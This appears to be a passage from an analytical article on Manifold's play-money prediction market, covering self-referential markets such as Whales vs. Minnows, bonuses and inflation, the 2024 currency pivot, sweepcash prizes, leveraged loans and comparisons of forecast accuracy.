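Manifold recognises the problem in its community guidelines, which give "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question that can never resolve. Moderators may make such questions unranked and withdraw the liquidity that Manifold would otherwise add. Because traders can't borrow against bets in unranked markets, anyone who bets against a large trader has to lock up their own mana for decades. With less liquidity, it also takes less mana to move the price. Both measures limit what people can gain from these markets but probably make the prices less accurate.

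### Whales vs. Minnows

Extinction questions are about the outside world, but in other markets whales bet on each other. The best-known case is Whales vs. Minnows, which ran in April 2023. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), in its listing for an episode that covered the market, described Manifold's purpose as "to have fun and estimate the probabilities of important events", but Whales vs. Minnows did not estimate the probability of any event outside Manifold.

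The question was whether the number of YES shares would reach a fixed multiple of the number of traders holding NO. Rich users could push the result towards YES by buying more shares. Their opponents recruited accounts to push it towards NO, since a newcomer with a tiny NO position counted as much as a wealthy trader. Participants eventually committed roughly $30,000, enough to buy about Ṁ3 million at the rate then. Manifold later refunded part of the money.

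Markets of this kind encourage people to keep spending. Someone about to lose a Ṁ100,000 stake may find it worthwhile to add Ṁ50,000 if that would reverse the result, and the other side can then make the same calculation. In an ordinary market, others can profit from a trader who bets too much on the wrong answer, but here betting more can make that answer right. The price reflects only who traders expect to give up first, and the advantage lies with people who can afford to keep betting or can bring in the most friends.

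Manifold responded by discouraging self-referential markets without banning them. It showed them to users less often, and moderators can make them unranked and withdraw their subsidies, though they may leave the subsidy in place if a market seems valuable. An undated version of the guidelines, which may predate later changes to Manifold's bonuses, sets the subsidies at Ṁ20 of liquidity and Ṁ5 for the creator for each of a market's first 50 traders. A self-referential market could therefore lose up to Ṁ1,000 of liquidity, and its creator up to Ṁ250. Traders who win mana in these markets can still use it to move prices on every other question on the site.

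## Does play money reward good forecasting?

Markets give more weight to people who can bet more. In theory this improves prices over time, because good forecasters win mana from bad ones. Suppose two traders have Ṁ1,000 each, and each bets the amount that would make their mana grow fastest in the long run if their own estimate were right. One thinks an event has an 80% chance and the other 60%, so the price settles at 70%. If the event happens, the first trader's balance rises to about Ṁ1,143 (1,000 × 80/70), and the second's falls to about Ṁ857 (1,000 × 60/70). On the next question, the first trader's estimate gets a third more weight than the second's.

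This works well only if betting is the main source of mana. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes zero-sum scoring, where one forecaster gains what another loses, from positive-sum scoring, where people gain on average by taking part. In a zero-sum game, a positive total means a forecaster is better than the other players. Bets on Manifold are roughly zero-sum, but the bonuses are positive-sum. The better forecaster above earned Ṁ143, while anyone on a full streak gets Ṁ150 for placing a small bet on each of six days.

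### Six ways to get mana

In 2024, the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum listed six ways bad forecasters could get mana. A frequent Manifold user replied that the pivot had dealt with all but about one and a half of them. Manifold has since changed its rules again, so some of the replies are out of date.

| Source of mana | The reply in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buying it | A real problem, though losing traders give good ones a reason to take part | Manifold still sells mana |
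| Asking popular questions | Creators pay for their own liquidity and earn only small fees | Creators again earn a bonus for each trader |
| Self-referential markets | Manifold hides them, and the large ones have died out | They are still normally unranked |
| Betting on one's own tasks | Without bonuses, this creates no new mana | Small bonuses are back |
| Gambling on credit and abandoning the account | Without loans, nobody can run up a debt | Loans are back |
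| Betting on news that is already out | Still possible, but far less profitable | Still possible |

The critic also worried about fortunes made under the old rules. The other user answered that the biggest winner from Whales vs. Minnows had since lost all the winnings on bad predictions, and that the second biggest was the third-best trader on ordinary questions. Top traders who also wrote popular questions had about ten times the wealth of the most successful creators who weren't top traders. If that is right, forecasting mattered more than bonuses for the richest users, at least in 2024.

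The reply about abandoned accounts no longer holds. Someone with Ṁ1,000 who borrows another Ṁ1,000 and loses everything owes Ṁ1,000. If they abandon the account, the winners keep mana that nobody has repaid, and the loser can start again with a new account. The critic says several of Manifold's all-time highest earners had used duplicate accounts. Manifold bans people it catches doing this, but the sign-up rewards are tempting. In April 2026, it offered Ṁ1,000 for verifying a phone number, on top of the starting balance and referral bonus, so a duplicate account could bring in mana that would cost about $30 to buy.

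Manifold encourages new traders to bet on news, writing in its FAQ that there is "a lot of mana to be made by being first to act". The critic found free mana for betting on day-old news among the first ten questions on the site, though the other user put such profits at a few cents, or occasionally a dollar or two. These bets correct prices, but they reward speed more than foresight. Much of the profit comes from liquidity provided by the question's creator. For this reason, a user asked in *Keep giving market creators more tools* (2025) to be able to withdraw liquidity before expected news.

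### Bonuses and inflation

Before the pivot, Manifold created new mana to subsidize markets. For each trader, it paid the creator Ṁ5 and added Ṁ20 of liquidity. These amounts fell to Ṁ1 and Ṁ5 after a market's first 50 traders, according to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*. Eliza (2025) explains in *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* how creators exploited these subsidies. A creator needed 20 traders to recover a Ṁ100 creation fee from the Ṁ5 bonus alone, but three or four were often enough because the creator could also bet against the liquidity that Manifold added. Some creators posted dozens of nearly identical daily questions, which crowded out other questions in the site's listings.

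The pivot ended the automatic liquidity payments, and they had not returned by November 2025. Creator bonuses had, at a lower rate for cheap markets:

| A Ṁ100 market with 50 traders | Before the pivot | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the creator | Ṁ250 | Ṁ150 |
| Liquidity added by Manifold | Ṁ1,000 | none |
| Traders needed to recover the fee from bonuses alone | 20 | 34 |

Manifold paid creators more per trader on larger markets, but not in proportion to the markets' cost. A commenter on Eliza's post calculated that a creator would need 100 traders to recover Ṁ1,000 and 5,000 traders, more than the site's total monthly users, to recover Ṁ100,000. Under these rules, creators usually lose mana by asking a question, so the complaint about popular questions is much weaker than it was.

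Daily betting is a steadier source of mana. A full streak at Ṁ25 a day earns Ṁ9,125 a year, or about $91 at the price of mana in early 2026, and sharing a market every day adds Ṁ1,825. These bonuses matter most to small accounts. A new user who bets every day for a month earns Ṁ700 on top of the initial Ṁ1,000, however good or bad the bets are. An active trader with an account worth about Ṁ121,000 reported making around Ṁ4,000 a month before the loan changes of early 2026, several times what the streak brings in.

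Less mana leaves the system than enters it. Users spend it on boosts, which promote a question, and on monthly subscriptions. In *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* (2025), one commenter pointed out that abandoned accounts also take mana out of use, while another blamed most of the past inflation on uncapped loans. Subscriptions remove less mana than their price suggests. In January 2026, the basic one cost Ṁ500 a month but raised quest rewards by half, which was worth Ṁ450 a month to someone who completed every daily quest.

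The one benefit the critic saw in inflation is that it works like a wealth tax on old fortunes. But it devalues mana that people won by forecasting just as much as mana they got in other ways.

### The 2024 pivot

Creating mana became expensive for Manifold because users could donate it to charity at Ṁ100 to the dollar. A $500,000 grant paid for the donations at first. Manifold planned to end the programme in March 2023 but changed its mind. Later that year, it announced a limit of $10,000 a month from 1 January 2024. Manifold (2023) acknowledged a "profound informal obligation" to people who had earned mana in order to donate it, but said this made its expenses hard to plan. It expected the limit to have little effect because monthly donations were typically well below $5,000.

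In April 2024, Manifold announced that from 1 May donating a dollar would take Ṁ1,000 instead of Ṁ100, and that a dollar would buy Ṁ1,000. It was preparing to offer cash prizes and wanted to be able to cover what it might owe. According to *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*, a LessWrong post, Manifold also ended loans and automatic liquidity payments at the same time, stopped users from sending each other mana, and planned to charge much more for creating a market.

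Users rushed to donate their mana to charity. Thunberg (2024) pointed out in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* that they could buy the same amount back for less a week later. Someone with Ṁ10,000 could give $100 to charity and then restore their balance for $10.

Austin Chen, who had recently left Manifold, answered questions under Thunberg's post. He said that users held mana worth about $1.2 million at the old rate, while the company had $1.5 million in the bank. He attributed this to "printing mana for bonuses and subsidies" to encourage people to use the site. Even so, he thought the new rate was "a terrible solution" and was trying to talk his co-founders out of it. Nathan Young, a user with $320 worth of mana, said he would have been open to negotiation, but that the short notice made him feel he was "being defected against". He also asked why Manifold needed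 to cut mana's value by 90% when 30% might have been enough.

Manifold softened the change. It lifted the monthly donation limit, and James Grugett said that inactive users could donate at the old rate until the end of the year. Users with mana tied up in bets could borrow against it to donate. One user received a loan for the full amount, repayable in January 2025, on condition that he didn't sell large positions before May.

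Manifold admitted to "absolutely bad vibes" but denied that this was a devaluation. It argued that nobody was financially worse off, because donors could still give everything at the old rate and other users gained a chance to win cash. It also pointed out that users had bought only about $130,000 of mana, while donations were on course to exceed $500,000.

Those figures show that Manifold had been generous, but an active user who wanted to keep betting and donate later lost 90% of what each mana could give to charity. Manifold also promised not to change the redemption rate again, yet within a year users could not exchange mana for anything. Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review*, updated in November 2026, lists charity donations as a use for mana, but Manifold's FAQ in April 2026 mentioned only creating, subsidising and betting on markets.

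By June 2025, a dollar again bought only Ṁ100, so Ṁ50,000 cost $500, up from $50 at the 2024 price. One user, who claimed to have "no prediction skills", said the price changes had left him with Ṁ50,000 just from being in the right place at the right time.

### Cash prizes and their end

Manifold offered cash prizes through a sweepstakes, a legal arrangement that Scott Alexander explained in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). Most American states ban gambling or require a licence for it, but companies may run prize sweepstakes. A customer buys one kind of token, gets a second kind as a free bonus, and bets those for money.

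On Manifold, the second kind was sweepcash. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, adults in 46 states could use it after proving their identity. They got some free for signing up and for daily streaks, and more as a gift with certain purchases. Staff chose which questions had a sweepcash market and resolved those markets themselves. Users could withdraw only what they won when a market resolved. Someone who bought at 30% and sold at 70% had to bet the proceeds again and win before withdrawing any cash. Users could not convert between mana and sweepcash, so skill at winning mana didn't earn them sweepcash.

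In early 2025, Manifold stopped issuing sweepcash and let markets due to close by 3 March finish. In a letter to investors, Manifold said that fewer people had used sweepcash than expected and that it had made the site confusing. American regulators had also become more lenient, which favoured established real-money sites such as Kalshi. The company added that more visitors were becoming regular users after the shutdown, though it had an obvious reason to present the decision to investors as a success.

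### Betting with borrowed mana

Loans are meant to make long-term prices more accurate by freeing some of the mana that traders would otherwise have tied up for years. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a version that returned 1% of the remaining stake each day. Under that rule, a trader would get back half the stake after 69 days and 97% after a year.

Loans had returned by mid-2025, and Manifold changed them repeatedly in January 2026. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced margin loans, which users could take on demand at 0.03% interest a day, or between 11% and 12% a year. Manifold soon restored free daily loans as well and limited margin loans to subscribers. By April 2026, the rules were:

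| Membership | Most a user could borrow | Maximum leverage | Margin loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% of equity | 2x | no |
| Plus | 100% of equity | 2x | yes |
| Pro | 200% of equity | 3x | yes |
| Premium | 300% of equity | 4x | yes |

A Premium subscriber with Ṁ10,000 of their own could borrow another Ṁ30,000 and hold Ṁ40,000 of bets. If those bets lost a quarter of their value, the subscriber's own mana would be gone, and any further loss would leave them in debt, which Manifold warns can happen. Manifold also limits new borrowing to 10% of equity a day and loans on any one market to 5% of equity, so a user would need at least 30 days and 60 markets to borrow the full amount.

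Leverage helps good forecasters grow faster, but it also gives overconfident ones more influence until they lose. Margin loans mainly suit quick trades. If the subscriber borrowed all Ṁ30,000 on margin and the bets returned 5% over a year, they would gain Ṁ2,000 but pay nearly Ṁ3,300 in interest. Users complained that borrowing on demand removed an advantage of the older system, which released mana slowly and so favoured patient bets. One active trader said that when free loans disappeared, he raised the smallest error he would correct from 1.8% to 4%.

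Manifold also briefly paid 5% annual interest on open bets. A user could create a question with an obvious answer, bet Ṁ100,000 on it and collect Ṁ5,000 a year without forecasting anything. Manifold ended the payments after finding that users were creating fake markets to collect them.

### How accurate have prices been?

These flaws would matter less if prices were accurate anyway. Manifold has said its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. It also says it beat every other prediction market platform at forecasting the 2022 US midterm elections and roughly matched FiveThirtyEight, a site known for statistical election forecasts. But the midterms were only one set of related events, and good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If 40% of questions resolve YES, a site that prices every question at 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its prices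 don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The critic pointed to a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, in which Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions from as many people as had traded in each market. The user who replied admitted that Manifold "did perform badly", but said that most of its later top traders had not yet joined or had too little mana to move prices. The critic also found that Manifold's prices were biased towards YES. The other user's calculations showed no such bias from July 2023 onwards.

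Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.111, against 0.168 for Manifold (lower is better). The two sites asked different questions, so this comparison is almost worthless. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p, so the score depends on how uncertain the questions are. Perfect forecasts would average about 0.111 on events with a 13% chance and about 0.168 on events with a 21% chance.

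The critic said that Metaculus also did better on questions that appeared on both sites, which is a fairer comparison. But that comparison came from Manifold's early days, when Metaculus had many more forecasters per question and some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten trades. A Manifold user wrote in a 2025 proposal that calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders, so some of those markets were probably too small to show how well the method can work. The evidence from the contest, the midterms and the Brier scores also predates Manifold's return to play money in 2025, so it comes from a site with different traders, bonuses and loans.

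Metaculus can reward good forecasters without a currency. It calculates a simple combination of everyone's forecasts and another that gives more weight to people with better records. The critic cited an experiment in which polls adjusted by an algorithm beat a prediction market, although unadjusted polls did worse than the market. Manifold could publish a similar weighted forecast next to its prices, and nobody could gain influence over that forecast by buying mana.

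Critics sometimes cite LK-99, a material that researchers in South Korea announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Other laboratories failed to confirm this. The encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)* quotes a Vox report from that August of "wildly varying odds" on prediction markets. Large swings can be reasonable when laboratories publish conflicting results, but a well-informed price should move only a limited amount on average. If it starts at 20%, the squares of all its later changes should add up to 0.16 on average, equivalent to one 40-point move. Repeated swings of that size would suggest overreaction, though a single question could exceed the average by chance.
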